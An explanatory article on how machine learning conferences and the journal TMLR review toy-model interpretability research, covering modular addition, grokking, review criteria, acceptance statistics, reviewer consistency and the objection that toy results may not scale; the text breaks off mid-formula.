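# How machine learning peer review judges toy-model interpretability research

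## Toy models and how conference review works

In toy-model interpretability, machine learning researchers train a very small neural network on an artificial task and then work out, in as much detail as they can, how the network solves it. A standard task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers train a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in chatbots, on pairs of numbers until it also gives the right sum for pairs left out of training. Then they study the network's weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, and find that the network represents the numbers it adds as positions on a circle.

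Suppose researchers fully explain how a small network trained only on sums works, and submit a paper about it to a conference, where machine learning researchers publish most of their work. The paper may well be correct in every line, but a reviewer still has to judge whether it helps anyone understand a chatbot. A chatbot has billions of weights, many thousands of times more than the small network, and learned from an enormous amount of text. The scaling objection is the criticism that a finding or method from a toy model may not hold or work in large models used in practice.

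### The vocabulary, by example

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) analyzes a network even simpler than the one-layer transformer. The network is a multilayer perceptron, a plainer and older design, with 24 neurons and 3,216 weights, and it adds numbers modulo 67. It is a toy model, a neural network kept small, and usually trained on an artificial task, so that researchers can study its workings in full. Modular addition is a synthetic task, meaning that a known rule generates the data. Other synthetic tasks include counting how often a symbol occurs in a sequence and checking whether the brackets in a string match.

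A second task in the same article makes the remaining terms easier to explain. The network receives thirty digits, each a 1 or a 0, and has to report whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are distractors. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on a fixed set of 1,200 such sequences. At first it memorised them, getting them right but doing no better than chance on new ones. Its large weights were scattered across all thirty digits. Much later, its accuracy on new sequences rose sharply. This kind of jump in accuracy on unseen examples, long after a network has fitted its training examples, is called grokking.

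Training pushed the network to give correct answers and to keep its weights small. The second pressure is called weight decay. Most of the weights had been drifting smoothly from the memorised solution towards the general one, and the sudden jump came when weight decay removed the last connections to the distracting digits. A plot of test accuracy would have shown the jump but not its cause. This explanation is an example of mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out.

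In the trained network, the connections from the first three digits, the neurons they feed and the connections from those neurons to the output form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's computation to see what depends on it. Setting the weights from the last 27 digits to zero should leave the network's answers unchanged. Cutting off any one of the first three digits should reduce its accuracy to chance, because the other two don't determine whether the three contain an odd number of 1s.

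### What a small network offers

The first advantage is that researchers know the correct answer. Addition modulo 67 has only 4,489 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check every one. In the thirty-digit task, the researchers also knew what a general solution should look like before they looked inside the network, so their explanation could have turned out plainly wrong. For modular addition, they didn't know this at the start and had to work it out. Pearce and colleagues placed the numbers on a circle for a smaller network, which then reached perfect accuracy with five neurons and twenty trained weights. They went back to the 3,216-weight network, which had received no such help, and found the same algorithm there. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for a chatbot, because for most prompts no rule determines a single right reply, let alone the right way of arriving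 at it.

Researchers can also inspect every part of a small network. The article shows all the weights of the addition network in a single picture and lets the reader watch them change over training. Pearce and colleagues compare such networks to the fruit flies of neuroscience, which are small enough for researchers to map their wiring synapse by synapse. Anyone can download the weights of some large language models, but nobody can look through billions of weights this way, and the companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep theirs private.

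Toy models can also be trained many times to see how much of a result is luck. The developer of a large chatbot cannot train it nine times to check this. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on the thirty-digit task under different settings, nine for each setting because training is noisy. With too little weight decay, the network never got past memorising. A moderate amount produced grokking, a larger amount made the network learn the rule straight away, and too much stopped it learning anything. A single run could not have shown that weight decay controls grokking.

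A sceptical reviewer can use that last result against the research, because if grokking disappears when the settings change, perhaps it is a peculiarity of the set-up. The addition network gives this worry some support. Trained in the most direct way, it never generalises, even with weight decay. It generalised only when Pearce and colleagues wrote at least one of its two weight matrices as a product of two others. They also acknowledged the larger gap, writing that it "isn't yet clear how to apply these techniques to today's largest models".

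### One paper's way through ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three large general machine learning conferences, along with the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each has a main track of fully reviewed papers, as well as workshops, which are smaller meetings on one subject with their own, usually lighter, review. The modular addition paper in this example goes to the main track.

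Authors remove their names from a paper and upload it to OpenReview, the website where ICLR runs its reviewing. The organisers first reject papers that break the rules, a step known as desk rejection. ICLR reported in its retrospective on the 2026 process that it had desk-rejected 779 submissions, a relatively high number that it attributed partly to papers citing publications that language models had invented. The program chairs, who run the whole selection process, checked every flagged case by hand.

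The paper then goes to reviewers, usually three to five, and to an area chair, who weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Each reviewer works alone at first. A review contains a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and an overall score out of ten. 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, about four per reviewer and four per valid submission.

Next the authors see the reviews and write a rebuttal, which is their reply to the reviewers before anyone makes a decision. If a reviewer has complained that sums are very different from language, the authors can add an experiment, narrow a claim or argue back. ICLR also lets them upload a revised paper during the discussion. Reviewers may then change their scores. Some authors give up along the way, and in 2026 they withdrew 5,042 papers, roughly a quarter of the valid submissions.

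When the discussion closes, the area chair reads the reviews, the rebuttal and any replies that followed, then writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs look it over, and the program chairs issue the decision. Scores strongly influence the decision but don't determine it, so the fate of a paper with middling scores can depend on whether a single area chair considers a complete explanation of a tiny network a contribution.

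### How NeurIPS, ICML and TMLR differ

NeurIPS and ICML follow the same outline, with reviews, rebuttal, area chair and decision, but NeurIPS has been more open than most about the final stage. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who argued for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully. It also describes a highly rated paper that was rejected because an area chair found a serious fault after the rebuttal that every reviewer had missed. Its authors had no chance to answer, because another round of replies would have added weeks to the schedule. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced a pilot for that year in which area chairs write an initial meta-review before the rebuttal, so that authors can see what the decision is likely to depend on. This could help a toy-model paper, since its authors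 would learn early whether the area chair shares a reviewer's doubts about scale.

Conference review follows a fixed calendar. According to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, full papers were due on 6 May and authors heard the result on 24 September, about twenty weeks later. Rejected authors who want to try again must wait for the next conference's deadline.

At ICML the area chair has much the same job, overseeing several reviewers and, under ICML's guidance, judging the "contributions and importance of the submissions relative to prior works". The 2026 conference also tested a way of handling reviewers' use of language models. Authors and reviewers each chose between two policies, and the organisers matched papers to reviewers accordingly. They hid a watermark in the submitted files that would make a language model put telltale phrases into a review. Mao reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair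 Experience* that reviewers who broke their policy had their own papers rejected without review, including one paper in his batch.

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a journal with no annual deadline, so authors submit when they are ready. An action editor does roughly what an area chair does at a conference, and the reviewers' main concern is whether the evidence supports the claims. The lack of an audience used to be a drawback, since people meet at conferences. It is less of one now because NeurIPS (2026) included 64 TMLR papers among the 88 journal articles in its programme, where they appear as posters alongside the main track.

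### The size of the system

NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICML submissions roughly doubled in a single year, from 12,107 in 2025 (according to the tracking site Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 in 2026 (according to the fact sheet ICML (2026) published for the Seoul meeting).

| Conference, main track | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
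|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The organisers present this as the rate among papers that received a decision, but only 13,763 papers did, and ICLR accepted 38.9% of those. An author who does not withdraw therefore has noticeably better odds than 27.4%, though the weakest papers are presumably the most likely to be withdrawn. ICML's fact sheet gives no count of withdrawals, so no corresponding figure is available for Seoul.

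Conference growth affects specialised subjects mostly by changing who reviews the papers. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025, with about thirteen papers to each area chair, and more of the area chairs were new to the job than before. NeurIPS acknowledged that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. It had also reduced its reliance on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to read, because some had used bids to collude, and it relied more on automatic matching. The NeurIPS chairs do not mention interpretability, but it is a young field with its own vocabulary, and a paper on modular addition can easily go to a reviewer who has never read another one. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, also write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers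 has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions.

### Whose reviews are public

ICLR publicly posts its reviews, the authors' replies and the area chairs' meta-reviews on OpenReview, including those for rejected papers. The 2026 round added 8,408 rejected papers to the record.

NeurIPS and ICML have no comparable archive of reviews for rejected papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists review scores for 5,275 accepted papers but only 251 rejected ones, out of about 16,000 that were not accepted. For ICML 2025, Paper Copilot has scores for 162 rejected papers, out of nearly 9,000 submissions that were not accepted. NeurIPS lets rejected authors choose whether to make their reviews public, and those who agree are unlikely to be typical. In NeurIPS reviews, the scaling objection would therefore appear mostly in papers that were accepted despite it. This makes ICLR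 the main source of evidence on how reviewers treat toy models.

ICLR's review record also has flaws, including a large one in the 2026 round. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a weakness in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed immediately. ICLR restored all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, froze the discussion and assigned every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The organisers found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. But the restored scores record only reviewers' initial opinions, so they can't be used to tell whether a rebuttal changed anyone's mind.

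Some of the reviews may also have been written with little human input. ICLR ran two detectors over all of them and told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely machine-written, but let the chairs decide how much weight to give those reviews. Raised scores can mislead even in an ordinary year. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end the discussion with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

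## What reviewers are asked to judge and what they criticise

Researchers can check a small network exhaustively, so the modular addition paper is more open to criticism about its importance than about its correctness. The written criteria also give reviewers far more freedom in judging importance.

### The written criteria at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR

In its 2026 instructions, ICML asks reviewers to rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, and then to give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. It tells them to judge soundness separately from impact, since a paper can be correct and rigorous even if its contribution is modest. Significance covers whether the problem is important, whether others are likely to build on the work, and whether its impact is broad or specialised. A reviewer who thinks only a few specialists care how a network does modular addition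 can therefore follow the instructions and give a paper on it 4 for soundness and 2 for significance.

Originality is less of an obstacle for interpretability papers, which usually explain a network without improving it. Both ICML and NeurIPS tell reviewers that a paper doesn't need a new method to be original, and that new insight into existing methods is equally valuable.

NeurIPS uses nearly the same headings, with "quality" in place of soundness. Its questions about significance include whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. A modular addition paper doesn't, because modular addition is easy to do without a neural network. But NeurIPS also asks whether the work advances understanding "in a demonstrable way" and whether it offers a unique experimental approach, and a good toy-model paper can do both. Reviewers decide which of these questions to emphasise.

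The overall scores also take into account the breadth of the experiments. To give a 5 ("accept"), reviewers at either conference should find the evaluation good to excellent. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject under both 4 (borderline accept) and 3 (borderline reject). ICML uses the same phrase under 4 (weak accept). Neither conference defines it. Experiments on modular addition can cover every possible input, so one reviewer could reasonably call the evaluation complete, while another could call it very limited because it covers a single task.

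ICLR asks its reviewers what problem a paper tackles, how well its approach is motivated, whether its results support its claims, and whether it contributes new knowledge and "sufficient value to the community". The last question leaves the most room to mark down a small study, because ICLR doesn't define how much value is sufficient. Reviewers may not reject a paper merely because it fails to beat the best existing results, and any extra experiments they request should be limited in scope and should test the paper's results more thoroughly. Read strictly, this means that a reviewer of a modular addition paper shouldn't ask for the whole analysis to be repeated on a large language model. Yet ICLR publishes two sample reviews for newcomers, and in the favourable one the reviewer asks for added results "for multiple domains".

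NeurIPS makes its area chairs partly responsible for fairness. In its handbook, it warns them that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment and reminds them that not every paper needs extensive computational experiments. It also asks reviewers who want a new experiment to explain what question it would answer, and to remember that authors may have limited computing power. These are requests, so they help only if the area chair shares the concern or notices when a reviewer ignores them.

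Where the criteria are vague, reviewers are likely to fall back on what their field usually rewards. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what machine learning values by annotating 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. The most common justifications in these papers were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, novelty and use of earlier work. A toy-model study can offer plenty of quantitative evidence, but it doesn't make anything faster or more accurate, and sceptics doubt that its findings generalise beyond the toy model. However, the sample predates most work in mechanistic interpretability, and it shows how successful authors presented their papers, which may differ from what reviewers cared about.

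### TMLR's two questions

TMLR, the journal without deadlines, asks reviewers to judge only whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers must answer yes or no to each question on the review form.

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* give more weight to whether the evidence supports a paper's claims than to whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Suppose the modular addition paper included the claim that neural networks do arithmetic by placing numbers on a circle. A reviewer should object, because one small network can't support such a general claim. The authors could then run experiments on other tasks and larger networks, or narrow the claim to the network they studied, which TMLR explicitly accepts. At a conference, narrowing the claim makes it easier to support but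 also makes it look less significant, which counts against the paper. This is much less of a problem at TMLR, which leaves significance out of the decision.

TMLR deliberately leaves the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" out of its criteria and asks about interest instead. A reviewer who is unsure whether anybody would be interested should assume that somebody would. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* add that papers meeting the two criteria deserve acceptance even when their contribution is modest. A complete explanation of a tiny network only needs to interest other interpretability researchers, and the authors don't have to show that a chatbot works the same way.

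TMLR can still reject a toy study. Its example of an uninteresting paper is a class report that reruns a published experiment without producing any generalisable insight. It also rejects papers that merely re-implement an idea others have already reproduced. A paper that only finds the familiar circle in yet another small network might well be rejected on these grounds. Generalisation still matters at TMLR, but the standard is much lower because the lesson only has to be useful to some researchers.

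TMLR considers significance when it awards certifications, which are public endorsements of accepted papers. It asks reviewers whether a paper deserves a "Featured" certification, meant for work that a leading conference would probably have chosen for a talk or a highlighted poster, and whether they would recommend the paper for presentation at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. A reviewer's doubts about scale can therefore keep a toy-model paper from being presented at a conference, but they are not a reason for TMLR to reject it.

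### The five contribution types at NeurIPS

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS tried to adapt one set of criteria to different kinds of paper. Authors had to assign each submission to one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpreted quality, clarity, significance and originality according to that type. The table lists the types with examples of modular addition papers that might fit them.

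| Contribution type | What it is for | A modular addition paper that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| General | Most submissions | An experimental account of how a trained network adds |
| Theory | Mathematical analyses and proofs | A proof that training leads to the circular solution |
| Use-Inspired | Work designed around a specific real-world application | None |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea too broad for one paper to validate | A new method of taking networks apart, tried first on addition |
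| Negative Results | A surprising negative finding and the reasons for it | Evidence that a trusted interpretability tool gives wrong answers about a network whose algorithm researchers already know |

An ordinary modular addition paper that only explains a network belongs in the General category. NeurIPS's (2026) examples for authors support this. They place *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an experimental study of training smaller networks cut out of larger ones, under General because its contributions are not theoretical.

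The NeurIPS guidelines make no allowance for experiments of limited scope in General papers, but they do for two other types. Reviewers of Theory papers shouldn't penalise a lack of experiments, and any experiments in the paper don't have to use the largest datasets. Concept & Feasibility papers may propose ideas too big for one paper to validate. The guidelines give the example of the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design that its authors tested on variants of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, without trying to cover other kinds of data. That looks like a helpful precedent for toy models.

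In return, reviewers hold Concept & Feasibility papers to a higher standard of originality and significance. They should expect an idea that could change how researchers approach an important class of problems, and experiments chosen to indicate that wider importance. The first demonstration that researchers can fully reverse-engineer a network that groks might have met this standard, but a later paper applying the same analysis to a slightly different sum would not. The NeurIPS handbook describes the type as being for a high-risk idea "with preliminary results", while the reviewers' guidelines require strong support for the claims and contrast these papers with workshop submissions, whose ideas may be only partly supported. Authors who rely on the handbook could therefore submit the kind of unfinished work that reviewers are told to mark down, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

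The remaining two types have narrower uses. For Use-Inspired papers, NeurIPS warns against use cases constructed artificially to make a methodological problem interesting, which rules out most synthetic tasks. Negative Results is more promising. One of its examples is a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who used partly artificial data to show that the standard explanations of why models generalise fail for neural networks. The artificial data didn't weaken the paper, because the result contradicted something most researchers believed. A toy model could also be used to challenge a common belief, since one well-understood network is enough to refute a claim about all networks.

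### What ICLR reviewers complained about

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) examines how reviewers use this freedom. The researchers collected over 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they used the language model GPT-4o to assign each strength and weakness reviewers mentioned to a fixed set of categories. Two of the researchers had developed these categories by annotating reviews by hand, and they chose the prompt that best reproduced their own labels.

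They then fitted a statistical model that predicted a reviewer's initial rating from the categories in the review and the length of its comments. The model sorted ratings into four bands: low (1 or 3), 5, 6, and high (8 or 10). A larger weight means the feature did more to separate the bands.

| Feature of the review | Weight |
|---|---|
| Complaints about novelty and contribution | 0.47 |
| Complaints about experiments and evaluation | 0.32 |
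| Length of the weaknesses section | 0.25 |
| Complaints about method and technical soundness | 0.23 |
| Complaints about motivation | 0.20 |

Complaints about what a paper adds therefore had about twice the weight of complaints about whether its method is sound. Reviewers' scores for separate aspects of a paper show a similar pattern, with the overall rating following the contribution score most closely and the soundness score next. This puts a paper whose main strength is being correct at a disadvantage. The weights deserve some caution, though, because the model didn't predict ratings very well. It scored 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and predicting from the length of the comments alone scored 0.43.

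Under novelty, reviewers complained most often about overlap with earlier work, a lack of originality and the lack of a clear contribution. Under experiments, the common complaints were weak or missing comparisons with other methods, too few datasets or a limited domain, missing ablations, and too little detail for others to reproduce the work. The complaint about datasets and domain applies to almost any toy-model paper, because these papers study one artificial task closely. Missing ablations should be a rarer problem, since interpretability researchers use ablation to test their explanations.

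These results cover ICLR papers on every subject, and Kargaran and colleagues don't report interpretability separately. A complaint about too few datasets may be fair for a paper that proposes a new image classifier but much less fair for one that explains a single network. The study is also correlational. A reviewer who already dislikes a paper may look for missing datasets, so the complaint could result from the low rating rather than cause it.

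Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reviewers raise the scaling objection against interpretability papers. A count would be hard to derive from Kargaran and colleagues' labels, even for ICLR as a whole, because the objection could fall under several of them. They class "synthetic or toy datasets only" as a complaint about data, small-scale experiments and poor generalisation across settings as complaints about experiments, and difficulty in scaling up a method as a complaint about technical soundness. A reviewer who writes that modular addition is too simple to teach us about language models might be making any of these complaints, or questioning the paper's motivation. Without a count, the evidence that reviewers raise the objection has to come from individual reviews.

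### What one sceptic can do

About two thirds of the ICLR papers in the study had four reviews. Suppose three reviewers like the modular addition paper and give it a 6, just above the acceptance threshold, while the fourth thinks the task is too small to matter and gives it a 3. The paper's average is 5.25, which is closer to the average for rejected papers (4.79) than to the average for papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance (6.26). If the fourth reviewer had also given it a 6, its average would have been 6.0, close to the poster average.

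The rating scale made the damage worse. In those two years reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a sceptic who thought 5 slightly too generous had to give a 3. The lowest score a paper received was most often a 3.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, makes it possible to put a rough number on the loss. He fitted a formula for the chance of acceptance to 28,476 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. In the formula, the logarithm of the odds of acceptance rises by 3.37 for each point in a paper's average score and falls by 0.14 for each point of standard deviation, a measure of how far its scores differ from one another. Replacing one of four 6s with a 3 lowers the average by 0.75 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 1.5. The change in the logarithm is therefore

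$$-3.37 \times 0.75 - 0.14 \times 1.5 \approx -2.7,$$

which cuts the odds about fifteenfold. A paper with a 90% chance of acceptance would be left with a little under 40%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the lower average, and the disagreement itself costs little. The formula pools years with different rating scales and knows nothing about what the reviewers wrote, so an area chair who finds the sceptic's argument weak can still accept the paper.

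The sceptic may also raise their score after the rebuttal. OpenReview normally overwrites old scores with new ones, but Kargaran and colleagues had saved the scores from both before and after the rebuttal. In 2024, 81% of scores stayed the same and 17% rose. In 2025, the figures were 75% and 23%. Only about 1% fell in either year, so authors risked little by replying. The most common changes were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5. If the sceptic in the example went from 3 to 5, the paper's average would rise to 5.75, closer to that of a typical poster again.

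A change like that can decide whether a paper is accepted. In 2024, 58% of papers whose average score rose were accepted, compared with 12% of those whose average stayed the same. In 2025, the figures were 56% and 8%. But conferences rank papers against each other, so a rise helps only if competing papers don't rise as much. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of submissions, and nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards.

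The best predictors of a change in a reviewer's score were their own initial score and the average score of the other reviewers. Reviewers who started low were more likely to raise their scores, especially when the other reviewers had scored the paper higher, as with a lone sceptic. They may have found the rebuttal convincing or given way to the majority. Kargaran and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no comparison group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

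The content of authors' replies was less clearly linked to changes in scores. Replies backed by evidence tended to go with rising scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones, but the estimated weights of these strategies varied a good deal from one run of the analysis to the next. Statements of agreement or disagreement without evidence also went with rising scores. The finding is too uncertain to show that a new experiment will persuade a reviewer who doubts the value of toy models.

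### When two committees judge the same paper

In the example, the paper's chances depended on whether the conference happened to assign it a sceptical reviewer. NeurIPS has twice measured how much such luck matters. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chairs. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The committees accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101, but they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, so the other committee rejected about half of its choices.

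Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Reviewers and area chairs didn't know that a second committee existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. With a different committee, about half of the accepted papers would again have changed, and a rejected paper would have had a 15% chance of acceptance. The process had not become noticeably less consistent as the conference grew.

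The 23% figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest. No comparable experiments exist for ICLR, but Huang used its public scores to simulate pairs of committees and estimated disagreement at 20–25%. His method somewhat underestimated disagreement when he tested it against the NeurIPS experiment, so the true figure for ICLR may be higher.

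Part of this inconsistency is indecision. The organisers of the 2021 experiment showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Other disagreements arose because one committee had found an error or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed. Some were real disputes about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of its limitations. A dispute about whether a toy-model result matters would be of this last kind, and more careful reading might not resolve it. On 24 papers, every member of one committee agreed to accept and every member of the other agreed to reject.

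Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and the reviewer's own view of that particular paper. After they removed leniency, the remaining variance was split about evenly between shared quality (1.28) and personal opinion (1.27). They didn't find this surprising, because reviewers judge rigour but also subjective qualities such as novelty.

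Higher review scores also do not reliably identify papers that become influential. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no meaningful correlation between review scores and citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that they could trace to other venues, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, but the result gives no reason to expect a toy-model paper narrowly accepted with middling scores to have less influence than other accepted papers.

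Cortes and Lawrence warn conferences against simply making their reviewers agree more, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. If every reviewer believed that small networks can't teach anything about large ones, two committees would consistently reject the same toy-model papers. When reviewers differ, such a paper has a chance of reaching some who judge it on other grounds.

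## The objection that toy results may not scale

A reviewer who asks whether the modular addition paper scales may have any of several doubts. Grokking may never happen in a chatbot, or a chatbot may do sums differently. The analysis may be too slow for a large network, or may work only on sums. Researchers may have picked a task that suits their tools. Or the paper may be correct but not useful. An experiment that settles one of these doubts may not address the others, so authors who misread the reviewer can spend the whole rebuttal on the wrong experiment.

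### Five doubts and the evidence for each

Only observations of large models can show whether grokking happens in them. The right response to this objection is therefore a bigger experiment, but the training has to resemble a chatbot's, so training a larger network on sums isn't enough. Even within modular arithmetic, results from one setting are a poor guide to the next. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of network sizes that grokked reliably narrowed as the prime grew. With the primes 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay in all ten training runs.

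A large model might also give the right sums by a different mechanism. Its accuracy doesn't show which mechanism it uses, so a bigger experiment helps only if researchers look inside the model and use ablation to test the parts they find. They also need to say what would count as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two models might correspond. They might do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Trott regards doing the same job as the minimum.

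Even if large models use different mechanisms, the toy result may still be useful. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires, because those models learn many tasks at once. A network trained on one task could then show the simplest mechanism that can perform it. That would be a finding about the task and would not establish how a chatbot performs it.

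Some doubts about the method concern how much work it takes. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), large models take much more time and resources to analyse because the relevant computation may be spread over many components. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while a chatbot's behaviour can unfold over thousands of tokens. Stephen Casper has complained of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". He thinks interpretability researchers should treat their work as getting software to write programs equivalent to the network. If he is right, working out small networks by hand develops a skill that won't help with large ones.

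If the doubt is that a method would take too much time and computing power on larger models, a bigger experiment is the right response, as long as the researchers report the hours and computing power it took, preferably at several sizes so that readers can see the trend. But the method may also be too specific to its task. For example, someone who already suspects that an addition network places numbers on a circle knows what to look for. Repeating the analysis on a larger addition network would show that the method is practical at that size, but not whether it works on other tasks. A second small task, with a solution the researchers hadn't guessed, would be better evidence and take much less time and computing power.

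Choosing easy tasks creates a different problem. If researchers study tasks with neat solutions and publish only the networks they manage to explain, readers will conclude that networks are neater than they are. Using a larger model doesn't correct this, because researchers can pick out neat behaviours there too. The remedy is to choose tasks by a stated rule before looking inside any network, and then to report the failures. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspects, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), that the field's successes, including those on large models, come from the most prominent and legible structure in a network. The team sees little progress on the many messier rules of thumb that also affect performance.

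Studying a larger model does not settle the doubt about usefulness, since a true statement about a chatbot can also be useless. A result would answer that doubt if people could use it, for example to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The linguist Christopher Potts defends interpretability against its sceptics but shares some of this impatience. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he asks for analyses of problems that matter, and not only of toy problems that researchers choose to illustrate a method in the hope that others will find a use for it.

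### Grokking as an edge case

The most developed published version of the objection combines the doubt about whether a phenomenon occurs in practice with the doubt about usefulness. In the ICML position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) discuss what they call edge cases, behaviours that challenge researchers' intuitions but hardly appear in practical uses of neural networks. Their three examples, all popular subjects at the main conferences, are grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis. In double descent, a network's error on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well if trained alone.

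The argument that grokking is an edge case rests on earlier studies. Researchers have mostly produced it on small algorithmic datasets, and it becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Earlier attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings had failed. Researchers have induced it on other data, such as images, but only by starting the network with far larger weights than usual. The choice of measure also makes grokking look more dramatic, because a plot of accuracy can show a sudden jump where a plot of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, looks much less remarkable.

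If this is right, people training chatbots don't need a way to prevent grokking. Engineers might use a narrow explanation of a common fault to remove it, but a narrow explanation of grokking would have no such use, and Jeffares and van der Schaar compare finding one to solving a puzzle. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticised scientists for saving a theory by adding a new assumption whenever an observation didn't fit. They argue that an explanation made to fit one phenomenon after the fact is similar because it yields no predictions about anything else.

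They point out that every network already has one perfect explanation, because anyone with the weights can calculate each step from input to output, and each adjustment during training. These calculations predict the network's behaviour exactly but reveal no general principle, which is why completeness alone may not impress a reviewer. The modular addition analysis is better because its explanation, that the network places numbers on a circle, is far shorter than a list of weights and gives researchers something to look for in other networks.

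Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these phenomena, but as edge cases that test broad theories, as happened with double descent. Standard theory held that beyond a certain size, a model would only get worse on new data. Double descent contradicted this, which mattered to anyone deciding whether to build a larger model. Jeffares and van der Schaar find broader value in work on grokking too, and credit the 2023 study of modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues with prompting researchers to look for measures that reveal steady progress beneath a sudden jump. Work on grokking also led others to find and fix a numerical instability in softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. A reviewer therefore can't cite their paper as a reason to reject grokking research in general, and its argument doesn't apply to a toy model of something that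 large models plainly do.

### The prime number theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a worthless explanation to show how easily one can fit the data. They took a network that groks, rounded its weights to whole numbers at each stage of training and counted how many were prime. The count rose along with accuracy on unseen examples. They did the same for networks of increasing size that showed double descent, and the number of primes also tracked performance. One could then speculate, they write, that training favours prime weights because of some hidden arithmetic in the data.

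The real reason is simple. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight has to reach at least 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the smallest prime. In the grokking experiment, most weights started at random values between

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

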